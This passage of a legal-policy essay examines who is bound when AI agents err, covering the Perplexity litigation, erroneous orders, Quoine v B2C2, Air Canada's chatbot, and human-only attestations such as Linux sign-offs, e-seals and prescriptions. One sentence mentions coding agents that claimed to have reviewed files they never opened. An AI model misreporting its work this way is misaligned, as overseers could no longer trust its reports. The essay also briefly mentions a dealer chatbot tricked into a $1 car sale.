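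Goldman also thinks that providers may still face liability. The court's reasoning gives judges grounds to look closely at how much a provider does for its users, and a provider that does too much could become the legally relevant actor. Goldman compares a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, a company that supplied ticket brokers with software for getting scarce tickets. RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through many internet addresses, which made them harder to block. Nobody knows how much the provider of an AI shopping agent could do before a court would treat it as the legally relevant actor.

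On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, as FindLaw reported. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, as Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon says server evidence contradicts something Perplexity told the judges. This could matter if the disputed statement concerns how the assistant reached Amazon, because the August ruling depended on users reaching Amazon through their own computers. The case is back in the district court, and no court has ruled on the contract claims.

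Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". They had agreed to those conditions as customers. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant, citing security, privacy and transparency. Constantin adds that Amazon accuses Muse of browsing without identifying itself and apparently storing customers' login details. Meta has said that Muse uses passwords and payment methods from secure storage and can't see them.

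Amazon argues that Muse should respect a merchant's decision not to take part, as a food delivery app should respect a restaurant's. The comparison has some force, since a merchant that can't tell which customers are software can't easily protect itself against software failures. But Amazon also has commercial reasons. It complained that agents bypass the personalisation on its shopping pages, though many customers may regard bypassing it as a benefit. In the August opinion, Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

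Goldman is uncomfortable with both sides' positions. If websites can impose any access rule by contract, people may break rules they have never read during ordinary browsing. If websites can't, a company that has clearly refused to deal with agents must accept them anyway. A reasonable compromise might let merchants require agents to identify themselves but make it harder for merchants, at least those as large as Amazon, to exclude agents altogether. That would be a new rule for a legislature to make, because contract law ordinarily lets sellers choose their customers.

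The seal supplier could likewise announce that it takes orders only from people. If the manufacturer's agent sends an order anyway, the supplier can refuse it. If the supplier knows that software sent the order and ships the seals regardless, it has probably accepted the order by shipping, and the manufacturer owes the $40,000 even though the supplier had said it didn't take orders from software.

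## Commitments that nobody intended

Suppose the manufacturer wants 2,000 seals, but its agent misreads a planning file and sends a correctly formatted order for 20,000 at the usual $20 each. Nobody at the manufacturer knows about the $400,000 order until the lorries arrive. The rules of attribution treat the order as the manufacturer's, but they don't settle whether the supplier can enforce it.

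The mistake wastes less money than the manufacturer is billed. Suppose each seal cost the supplier $14 to make, and the 18,000 extra ones would sell elsewhere for only $4 each because they fit a single model of pump. The mistake has then wasted $10 per seal, or $180,000. If the manufacturer can cancel the extra seals, the supplier bears that loss. If the manufacturer has to pay for them, it loses $288,000 even after reselling them, because it bears the $180,000 loss and also pays the supplier $108,000 in profit.

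### Three ways to treat the order

Under strict attribution, the manufacturer owes the full $400,000, whatever it allowed or expected. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin credits a writer named Oliver with the argument that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts for them makes an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. On this view, the manufacturer didn't need to know the quantity because it had already agreed to accept the agent's choice. A court then doesn't have to ask what the agent intended, but it must treat the manufacturer as having agreed to any terms in advance, which few buyers would knowingly do.

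The manufacturer may have a defence under apparent authority, which depends on what it led the supplier to believe. Suppose the manufacturer told the supplier that its purchasing system would place all future orders for seals, and the system then placed twelve orders of about 2,000 seals each. The message supports the supplier's belief that the system could buy seals, but the twelve orders suggest a limit on how many.

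The doctrine is hard to apply to software if the supplier asks about the quantity and the agent replies that it has full authority to buy 20,000. A human buyer's claim to have authority wouldn't create apparent authority, because the employer didn't make it. But if the agent is only a tool, its reply is the manufacturer's own message, and the supplier has good reason to believe it. The manufacturer can also lose the defence later by ratifying the order, which it does if it discovers the mistake and starts fitting the extra seals into pumps anyway. The law firm Venable's guide, *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026), explains that a principal can ratify an unauthorised act by knowingly accepting its benefits.

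The optional article 8 of the Model Law starts from strict attribution but makes an exception. The supplier cannot rely on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it. The table applies the three rules to the order for 20,000 seals.

| What happened | Strict attribution | Apparent authority | Article 8 |
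|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier had no reason to doubt the quantity | Manufacturer bound | Bound, if it had presented the agent as its buyer | Bound |
| Twelve earlier orders were for about 2,000 | Bound | Probably not bound | Probably not bound |
| As above, but the agent had made a tenfold error the month before and the manufacturer did nothing | Bound | Probably not bound | Probably bound, unless the ordinary law of mistake helps |

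The last row looks odd, because a supplier that recognised the mistake could still hold the manufacturer to it. Article 8 avoids the worst of this by leaving the law of mistake in place. But the first condition could become harder to meet as people learn how agents fail. Gilbert + Tobin object that with AI "the unexpected is to be expected", and cite a test in which shopping agents exceeded the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time. They also cite a case where someone got a General Motors dealer's chatbot to sell a new car for $1. The buyer obviously knew that the dealer didn't expect this, but a dealer that puts a chatbot on a public website can probably expect people to try to trick it.

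UNCITRAL's guide partly answers this by telling courts to consider the particular action in light of all the circumstances. A manufacturer might know that its agent sometimes gets a delivery date wrong and still have no reason to expect an order ten times too large. The guide also records a suggestion made during drafting that an action is unexpected if the party, had it known, would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. By that standard, an order for 2,100 seals would probably not count as unexpected, but one for 20,000 would.

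A successful defence under article 8 would only stop the supplier from relying on the order it received. It wouldn't change the order to one for 2,000 seals, so a manufacturer that still needs seals may have to place a new order.

### Whose error UETA excuses

American law seems to offer more help. Section 10 of UETA, which appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, lets an individual undo some transactions in which they made an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, but only if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it.

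Suppose a plumber types 200 seals instead of 20 into a supplier's automated order page, which has no confirmation screen. The plumber can get out of the order if they promptly tell the supplier, follow reasonable instructions for returning the seals, and haven't used or benefited from them. The supplier can't remove this right in its terms. The rule gives sellers a reason to add a confirmation screen. If the page had one, the plumber would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

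UETA excuses people who make mistakes when dealing with machines, but not companies like the manufacturer, whose own software made the error. The drafters' official comment calls this a "system error" and says that the individual's right to undo a transaction doesn't cover it.

Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read the section more broadly. They suggest that a customer whose shopping assistant buys 100 mugs instead of one could reverse the purchase if the assistant offered no way to catch the error. But the statute requires an error "made by the individual", and a customer who asked for one mug made none. The paper's advice to let customers review a purchase before it becomes final is still sensible.

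Another part of section 10 could help the manufacturer if the two companies had agreed on a way to detect errors. Suppose the supplier's system was meant to query any order more than twice the size of the last one, but didn't. If the manufacturer had followed the agreed procedure and the query would have revealed the mistake, the manufacturer could avoid the order. The section covers only errors "in a transmission between parties", so the supplier might argue that it excludes the misreading of the planning file, which happened before the order was sent. But the official comment treats a mistyped quantity as covered, which favours the manufacturer.

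The parties' contract and the law of mistake govern everything else. Under the American test, as Stern and Greenwood summarise it, a party can get out of a contract if its mistake concerned a basic assumption and materially hurt it, and if it didn't bear the risk of that mistake. In addition, either the other party must have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. In their example, an assistant books a hotel in Paris, France, for a customer attending a conference in Paris, Texas. The hotel would ordinarily have no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the assistant had left a note mentioning the conference in Texas.

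In the seals example, the manufacturer would probably find the risk part of the test hardest to meet. It chose to let software place orders without review, and a court could decide that it thereby accepted the risk of a bad order.

### Thirteen trades in Singapore

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns a much larger pricing error, with software on both sides. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, which come from standing offers that let others buy and sell at any time. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program to match. The program could no longer get outside prices and stopped posting new offers to trade ether for bitcoin.

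Over the next six days, the existing offers ran out. B2C2, another trader, used software that needed a price to work from even when the market was nearly empty, so Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether. On April 19, because of the shortage of offers, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which by then was B2C2's.

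The result was 13 trades at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin per ether, when the going rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, pointing out that filled orders were irreversible under Quoine's terms. Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had been mistaken about the price.

Under Singapore law, that defence depends partly on what the other party knew. A contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew about the mistake. A court can also set the contract aside if the other party should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But no person at B2C2 knew about the trades when the programs made them.

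The majority looked instead at what Boonen knew. Unlike most AI agents, B2C2's software was deterministic, so its behaviour reflected choices Boonen had made in advance. The judges asked whether Boonen had set the fallback price to take advantage of a trader's mistake, knowing or having reason to know that only a mistaken trader would accept it. They considered Boonen's knowledge from the time of programming until the trades took place.

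They found that Boonen had not. Boonen had lowered the fallback from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10, mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unusual happened. The majority also thought that the customers' mistake was not about a term of the contracts. Both programs had worked as designed, and the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim, and the court left the amount of damages for later.

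Jonathan Mance dissented, and would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. Boonen had in effect answered that question at 6:15 the morning after the trades, in an email to Quoine headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and would have let Quoine undo the trades, since neither B2C2 nor anyone else had shown that the reversal would harm them.

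The majority reasonably replied that traders who let programs deal for them had chosen not to bargain for a final check of each contract. But its test makes relief very rare, because a programmer usually has no particular future mistake in mind. Mance's test catches absurd results better but helps less in closer cases. No sensible trader would pay 250 times the going rate, but a manufacturer might order ten times its usual number of seals because it has won a large contract.

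The majority's approach also fits language-model agents poorly. Nobody at the company that trained the model chose the figure of 20,000, and the same instructions might produce 2,000 next time. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for software that could be said to have "a mind of its own". A court could look instead at what the person running the agent knew, which the majority also thought relevant.

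### What a company knows through its software

Suppose that overnight the supplier's sales agent accepts the order for 20,000. The outcome under both article 8 and the law of mistake then depends on what the supplier knew, although none of its employees had seen the order.

If only people's knowledge counts, the supplier knew nothing of the error, however glaring it was. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik pointed out, in a commentary that the Singapore court quoted, that this would make anyone who automates their contracts immune to the doctrine of one-sided mistake. But treating the supplier as knowing everything its software has processed, as agency law might, could attribute too much knowledge to it, especially if the rule also covers what the software could reasonably have inferred, as Mik fears.

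The supplier's agent might have access to the twelve earlier orders, an old email saying that the manufacturer builds 1,500 pumps a month, and a trade article about falling demand for pumps. A capable model could combine these and conclude that 20,000 must be wrong. But it could draw thousands of other conclusions from the same material. If suppliers were treated as knowing all of them, they could never be confident that an order was safe to fill, and they would have a reason to buy software that reads fewer documents.

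It would be more workable to hold the supplier to what a competent clerk handling the order would have noticed. The clerk would see the twelve earlier orders but wouldn't search the trade press. The supplier should also be treated as knowing anything its software flagged. If the agent's log reads "quantity unusual, accepting anyway", the supplier can't plausibly claim ignorance. It also shouldn't benefit from switching off such warnings, because courts already treat people who deliberately ignore the obvious as knowing it.

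The same standard can work against the manufacturer. If the supplier's system sends back a confirmation for 20,000 seals and only the manufacturer's agent reads it, a competent buyer would have spotted the extra zero, so the manufacturer would find it hard to argue that it had no chance to object.

UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind in these cases. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. They left the matter to judges because laws on intention and knowledge vary widely between countries.

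### Air Canada's chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is narrower than the rule people often cite it for, that a company is bound by what its AI promises. After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy, explained on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, excluded applications made after travel.

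Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to trust one part less than another.

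In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information on which they reasonably rely. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. It didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract or changed the terms of one. Nobody disputed that Moffatt had bought the tickets, and the question was whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won on that ground, but taking care doesn't excuse a buyer from paying an invoice.

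The practical difference was small for Moffatt, because the damages roughly equalled the discount the chatbot had described, but it would be larger for the manufacturer. The decision has little bearing on the order for 20,000 seals. It is more relevant to the false inspection statement, since the water company also relied on information from software, but even there it carries limited weight. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, described it as a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

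### Who should pay for the surprise

The first argument for strict attribution is that users can easily blame their software. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, observe that current AI agents don't have intentions as people do, so laws that make liability depend on intention might let companies escape it by using AI. They would apply objective standards instead, and regard the people who design, deploy and use the software as the real parties in interest. They mainly discuss areas such as copyright and criminal law, but a manufacturer that regretted an order could make the same excuse in a contract dispute.

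*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes "machine intent" as a contractual fiction. It says courts have long inferred or imputed intent to serve the law's purposes.

Strict attribution also gives a reason to prevent mistakes to the manufacturer, which is the company that can test the agent and cap its orders. A supplier that had to investigate every order might stop accepting orders from software, or charge more for them.

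But objective standards don't have to be strict. Mance's test is objective, and so is asking what a reasonable supplier would have noticed. Ayres and Balkin's argument is a good reason to ignore the manufacturer's private wishes, but not to let the supplier profit from an obvious mistake. Under a strict rule, a supplier that suspects an extra zero earns $108,000 by keeping quiet, even though a phone call could prevent $180,000 worth of seals from being wasted.

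A compromise would let the manufacturer cancel the extra seals but make it reimburse the supplier's wasted costs, unless the supplier should have noticed the error before making the seals. The manufacturer would usually pay $180,000, which is still a strong incentive to cap its agent's orders, and the supplier would gain nothing by keeping quiet about an error. This would work less well where goods change hands quickly, because cancelling a sale is much harder once a third party has paid for the goods. B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin before Quoine reversed the trades.

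American courts have yet to settle who is responsible when an AI agent makes a mistake. In its overview *Agentic AI Part II*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects them to draw on existing law such as agency, product liability and contract. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity's shopping assistant left the question open.

Companies can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing on a rule in advance, as some trading platforms do when they reserve the right to reverse erroneous trades. Quoine had tried this with a risk statement on its website, which warned that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that the warning was not part of the contract because Quoine hadn't given users enough notice of it. The manufacturer and the supplier could state in their signed agreement that no order above 5,000 seals binds either company until a named person at the manufacturer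 confirms it.

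## Attestations reserved to people

The manufacturer and the supplier can require a named person to confirm large orders, and they can later agree to drop that requirement. Some attestations must be made by a person, and the parties cannot agree otherwise. E-SIGN, the federal statute that protects contracts formed by software, has a separate rule for notarised and sworn documents. They can be electronic if they carry the electronic signature of "the person authorized to perform those acts", and notary laws require that person to be a human being.

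There are good reasons to be stricter about attestations than about contracts. If an agent orders too many seals, the manufacturer usually finds out when the delivery and invoice arrive. But a false statement that a batch of pumps passed inspection leads the water company to believe it needn't check them, so the error can stay hidden until something leaks. The manufacturer's incentives also differ, because surplus seals cost it money, whereas wrongly passing a batch lets it ship its pumps on time. And the water company, unlike the seal supplier, wasn't a party to the deal.

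These reasons apply as much to careless people as to careless software, so a rule that only people may sign needs another justification.

### What a Linux developer certifies

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone, has one of the clearest rules of this kind. Developers propose changes to the kernel as patches, which maintainers review and merge. Anyone who submits a patch must add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. By adding it, they certify the statements in a short text called the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO).

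Many people assume that the signer claims to have written the code. The kernel developer Laurent Pinchart (2025), in *What about trust?*, corrected a reader who thought so by quoting the certificate. The signer certifies one of the following:

- they created the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the stated open source licence
- it builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable licence
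- somebody else who certified one of these points gave it to them directly, and they haven't changed it

Anyone who signs off on a Linux kernel patch accepts that the record, including their name, is public and permanent. The kernel project adopted sign-offs in 2004, after the company SCO sued IBM over code that SCO said IBM had put into Linux. A sign-off therefore certifies that the signer has the right to pass the code on, and doesn't cover whether the code works.

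Developers dispute whether a language model's code can meet the first or second point of the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Someone who typed a one-line request may not have created even part of the result, and can't tell whether the model has reproduced another person's licensed code. A program that compared the patch with a large archive of published software might detect such copying better than the signer could. A human signature therefore isn't obviously better evidence than a machine's on the narrow question the DCO was written to settle.

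The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags" because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.

The word "legally" is questionable. Under the rules of attribution, a line that an agent adds with its user's permission would probably count as the user's own. Software often adds the line anyway, since Git, the program that tracks changes to the kernel, has an option that does so. The rule makes more sense as a demand that a person look at the patch and decide to sign, because attribution would let the project hold someone responsible even if nobody had looked at it.

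The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit, and not to submit what they can't. If contributors ignore this, maintainers may reject their work without reviewing it in detail, a small penalty that falls on the person who chose to send the patch.

### The Assisted-by tag

The kernel project also tried to record when contributors had used AI. The first proposal, discussed in 2025, would have added configuration files for coding assistants before the project had set any rules for people. Vlastimil Babka considered this "premature", according to LWN, a news site that covers the kernel. He feared that developers would think the assistants now took care of everything.

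According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, Linux kernel maintainers agreed at their annual summit that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. The written policy came out with Linux 7.0. Other projects were stricter. Gentoo had banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and NetBSD requires its core developers' written approval for them.

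Linux kernel contributors disclosed AI use by adding an "Assisted-by" tag, and an early version of the kernel's documentation asked them to name the AI tool and the exact model. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated Christian Brauner's proposal to write only "LLM", since naming models gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, also asked whether the change would satisfy a maintainer who was deleting the tags before applying patches. The project adopted the shorter form in August.

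Jeff Layton wanted to drop the requirement altogether, partly because nobody had explained what the information was for. In the same month's debate on the Linux kernel mailing list, Greg Kroah-Hartman replied that maintainers wanted to know whether a contributor had used a language model, and that the tag was already useful for many patches in Kroah-Hartman's areas.

By October, most leading maintainers had given up on the rule that developers tag changes made with AI. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) describes their October 8 summit in Prague, drawing on LWN's report. Of the 18,533 changes made by then in the Linux 7.3 cycle, 1,884 (about 10%) carried the tag. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now used language models. Some hadn't read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared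 a backlash.

At that level of compliance, a missing tag is nearly useless as evidence that a patch was written without AI. If contributors had used AI for only half of all patches, and every tag was accurate, about 44% of the untagged patches would have involved AI. If they had used it for 90%, the share would be 89%. A reviewer who checked untagged patches less carefully would mostly be rewarding contributors for leaving the tag off.

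Corbet told the summit to enforce the requirement or drop it. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful, and Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested "Not-assisted-by" instead. The day after the summit, Sasha Levin posted a patch to remove the requirement, which Kroah-Hartman now supported, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Pinchart objected that the project should state clear expectations even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied sarcastically that developers should also give up compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, to prove they understand their work.

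Torvalds argued that understanding matters more than tools. But the comparison between AI models and compilers is weak, because the kernel project doesn't yet treat them alike. Its policy requires contributors to review every line a model writes, while hardly anybody reads the machine instructions a compiler produces.

By early November, the policy no longer had a section on the tag, but it still banned AI sign-offs. The guidelines on generated content still ask contributors to say which tools they used, what they asked for and how they tested the result. At the summit, maintainers suggested putting this information in the cover letter, a message that introduces a set of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) argues that nobody will then be able to tell from the permanent record whether AI introduced a defect, or which parts of the kernel are protected by copyright. The first complaint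 is reasonable, although a record that covered 10% of patches was already a poor guide. LPAR's further claim that the kernel's licence will become unenforceable goes too far, because people wrote decades' worth of the code and still hold copyright in it.

The tag failed because nobody could check whether a contributor had used AI. It is also hard to check whether a signer has read a patch, but the sign-off is still in use, partly because a missing one is obvious and partly because a maintainer can question the person named in it.

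### Leaving the last step to a person

The policy also sets out a procedure for AI assistants to find and fix bugs. The assistant must try to reproduce the bug, write a fix, test it, save the change without a sign-off and identify the responsible maintainers. It must then leave the result for a person to review, because "the assistant must never send anything itself". The Linux kernel documentation already included this instruction in August, alongside the tag. The wording is broad, but the instruction appears in brackets in the last step of the bug procedure, so it may not cover an assistant's other work.

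The same procedure requires the assistant to say explicitly if it couldn't build or test a fix, because unverified reports waste maintainers' time. So the project wants machines to make factual statements about their own work, but it won't accept those statements in place of a person's.

Machines also review patches. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a review bot called Sashiko and a budget from Meta for checking networking patches with several leading models. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, wrote in the Linux kernel's records in August that models might later apply patches that trusted people had already reviewed. The models would then be acting on a human attestation.

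### Signatures and seals

Under the European Union's 2014 eIDAS regulation, only a natural person (a human being) can create an electronic signature. A legal person, such as a company, creates an electronic seal, a category that the Linux rule lacks. Both signatures and seals come in an "advanced" version with technical safeguards and a "qualified" version, which also needs certified equipment and has stronger legal effects.

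| | Electronic signature | Electronic seal |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | A natural person | A legal person |
| Who must control the key, in the advanced version | The signatory alone | The legal person |
| Effect of the qualified version | The same as a handwritten signature | A presumption that the data are intact and came from that legal person |

The rule in the second row can accommodate software. A signatory must have sole control of the key, which is hard to reconcile with an agent using it unprompted. A company only has to control its key, and can do so through a server that follows the company's rules. Companies already seal invoices and account statements in bulk without anyone looking at each one.

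The manufacturer could let its agent seal the inspection statement in the same way. The water company would then have strong evidence that the statement came from the manufacturer and that nobody had altered it. But it would have no evidence that a person had looked at the seals in the pumps, and the law doesn't treat a company seal as such evidence. If a purchase contract calls for an inspector's signature, a company seal doesn't meet that requirement.

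Because seals are distinct from signatures, a reader who sees a seal knows that an organisation issued the document, and a reader who sees a signature can expect that a particular person approved it. American law is looser and lets a program attach an electronic signature on a company's behalf. The care behind a seal depends on the company's rules for applying it. If an agent can seal anything it writes, the seal will prove that the company issued a statement even when the statement is false.

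### Notaries, oaths and authors

When an American notary takes an acknowledgment, the notary confirms who the signer is and that the signer accepts the signature as their own, but not that the document is true. The Revised Uniform Law on Notarial Acts, a model statute that many states have adopted, defines the certifying officer as an individual and requires the signer to appear before that officer, in person or by video.

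Software could do part of a notary's job well. Online notarisation already uses programs to examine the signer's identity card and present questions that an impostor would struggle to answer. The case for a human notary rests on judging whether the signer is competent and is signing voluntarily. The model statute lets a notary refuse to act if not satisfied on both points. An elderly man whose nephew answers every question for him may still have a valid identity card. It's unclear how often notaries notice such things in a ten-minute appointment, but they can stop the transaction when they do.

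Sworn statements depend on the threat of punishment for perjury. A witness who swears to a statement they know is false can go to prison. An agent doesn't face that penalty, so its oath would be worth no more than its ordinary statement.

Courts do accept information from machines, though. Since 2017, the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a party introduce records from an electronic process without calling a witness to vouch for them, if a qualified person certifies that the process produces accurate results. For the seals, an engineer could support all 2,000 readings with one certification of how the gauge works and how often the company calibrates it, without claiming to have measured anything.

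Scholarly journals reserve authorship for people, for reasons closer to those of the Linux project. By January 2023, at least four papers and preprints had listed ChatGPT as an author. *Nature* said it wouldn't accept AI tools as authors, because authors are accountable for their work and AI tools can't be. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors took the same position that May. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, added that an AI tool can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. All three let researchers use AI if they disclose it.

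The medical editors ask each author to agree to be accountable for making sure that questions about any part of the work are investigated and resolved. An author can do this without having checked every line, which is impractical in the largest collaborations. In 2015, two teams of physicists published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with more than 5,000 authors, few of whom could have checked the whole analysis. A model could help investigate an error, but the journal needs someone who will still be there in five years and can't ignore the question.

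Authorship combines credit with responsibility. The journals' argument concerns only responsibility, so it doesn't show that a model contributed less than the 3,000th physicist. Journals could record a model's contribution elsewhere in the paper, and the disclosure rules more or less require that.

### Certificates that machines issue

Machines already issue one of the world's most widely used attestations. When a browser connects securely to a website, the site presents a certificate signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. The most basic type, a domain-validated certificate, states that whoever requested it controlled the site's domain name. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, issues these without any person reviewing the request:

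1. Software on the web server asks for a certificate for, say, the pump manufacturer's domain, and receives a random string.
2. It publishes the string at a set address on the website or in the domain's public settings.
3. The authority's computers look for the string from several places on the internet, so that an attacker who has hijacked one route can't easily fool them.
4. If they find it, the authority signs a certificate, and the server's software repeats the process before the certificate expires.

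A human reviewer would add almost nothing here because the claim is narrow, the check tests nearly the same thing that is claimed, and anyone can read the procedure. People would also be too slow, because industry rules have limited new certificates to a lifespan of 200 days since March 2026 and will limit them to 47 days from March 2029.

The certificate doesn't establish who runs the site or whether they are honest. A fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a bank's name can get one within minutes, so users are mistaken when they take the browser's padlock as a sign of honesty. For "extended validation" certificates, which also include the company's legal identity, industry rules require a person who didn't collect the evidence to review it before the authority issues the certificate. The industry thus lets machines certify claims that a fixed test can settle, and brings in a person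 when the evidence needs weighing.

Automated checks also fail. In 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug in the software that checked whether a domain's owner allowed it to issue certificates. If a request covered ten names that needed a fresh check, the software could check one name ten times and skip the other nine. Let's Encrypt had used the faulty procedure to issue about 3 million certificates that were still valid. The failure resembles that of the coding agents that claimed to have fully reviewed files they hadn't opened, but it didn't involve a language model.

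Let's Encrypt's response shows the value of having an organisation behind the machine. It announced the error, fixed it, identified the affected certificates and cancelled more than half of them within days. It left the rest in place for a while because cancelling them would have broken working websites. A certificate authority has strong reasons to act quickly, since browser makers can stop trusting it. They stopped trusting the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011, after hackers used its systems to issue hundreds of false certificates, and DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks.

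### Prescription renewals in Utah

A prescription is a much more consequential attestation than a web certificate. A qualified professional who writes one is telling the pharmacist that a drug is suitable for a particular patient. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which software from Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax rules for such trials under an agreement with the company.

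The software confirms that the patient is in Utah, retrieves their prescription history and asks the questions a doctor would ask about symptoms and side effects. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The trial covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder, and injections. The trial is limited to renewals, so a human has already decided that the patient should take the drug.

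Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software could act alone in that class. This is a sensible way to find common mistakes, but it provides little evidence about rare ones. Even if the doctors found no errors in 250 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%. If the software made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, the doctors would have only a 22% chance of seeing one during the review.

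Doctronic also obtained malpractice insurance covering the software. An injured patient could claim against the policy, and the insurer would have a reason to monitor the error rate after doctors stopped checking each case. The insurance replaces some of the protection lost by removing the doctor's signature, but it doesn't make the software suitable for more drugs.

The performance figure that Doctronic publicised at the start came from 500 urgent care cases rather than prescription renewals. The software's treatment plan matched the doctors' plan in 99.2% of them, or all but four. Agreeing with doctors about a sore throat is a different task from noticing that a patient's kidneys can no longer tolerate a blood pressure drug. The software's renewals should be compared with ordinary ones, which a busy doctor may approve after glancing at a screen or delay until the patient has run out of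 pills.

### Two hundred patches a day

A human signature adds something only if the human has time to form a view. Suppose agents send a maintainer 200 patches a day, and each takes ten minutes to read. Reading them all would take more than 33 hours, while eight hours of reading would allow only 2.4 minutes per patch. The project could find five reviewers, who would each need six hours and 40 minutes a day, or it could accept fewer patches. If it does neither and the maintainer still signs all 200, most of the signatures falsely imply that the maintainer had time to form a view of the patch.

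The workload of real kernel maintainers is less extreme but still heavy. Kicinski reported that two networking maintainers had merged 1,280 patches in one development cycle of nine or ten weeks. At ten minutes per patch, that comes to about 11 hours a week per person. This estimate excludes patches they rejected or sent back, and ten minutes isn't long to find a bug that depends on the exact timing of two events. Kicinski described the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed" and thought AI had probably driven a third to a half of the patches for new development.

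In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors working for the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the system was meant to speed up routine payments. If the figures are right, a rule required doctors to make these decisions, but they signed them with very little review.

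When software does a check and a person signs for it, the signature suggests that someone has already asked how accurate the software is. Readers have more reason to ask this themselves if the company says openly that software did the check.

### The person who takes the blame

Nominal sign-off is also unfair to the signer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the problem a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can end up taking the blame, even with little control over what happened, and that this protects the system and the company that built it.

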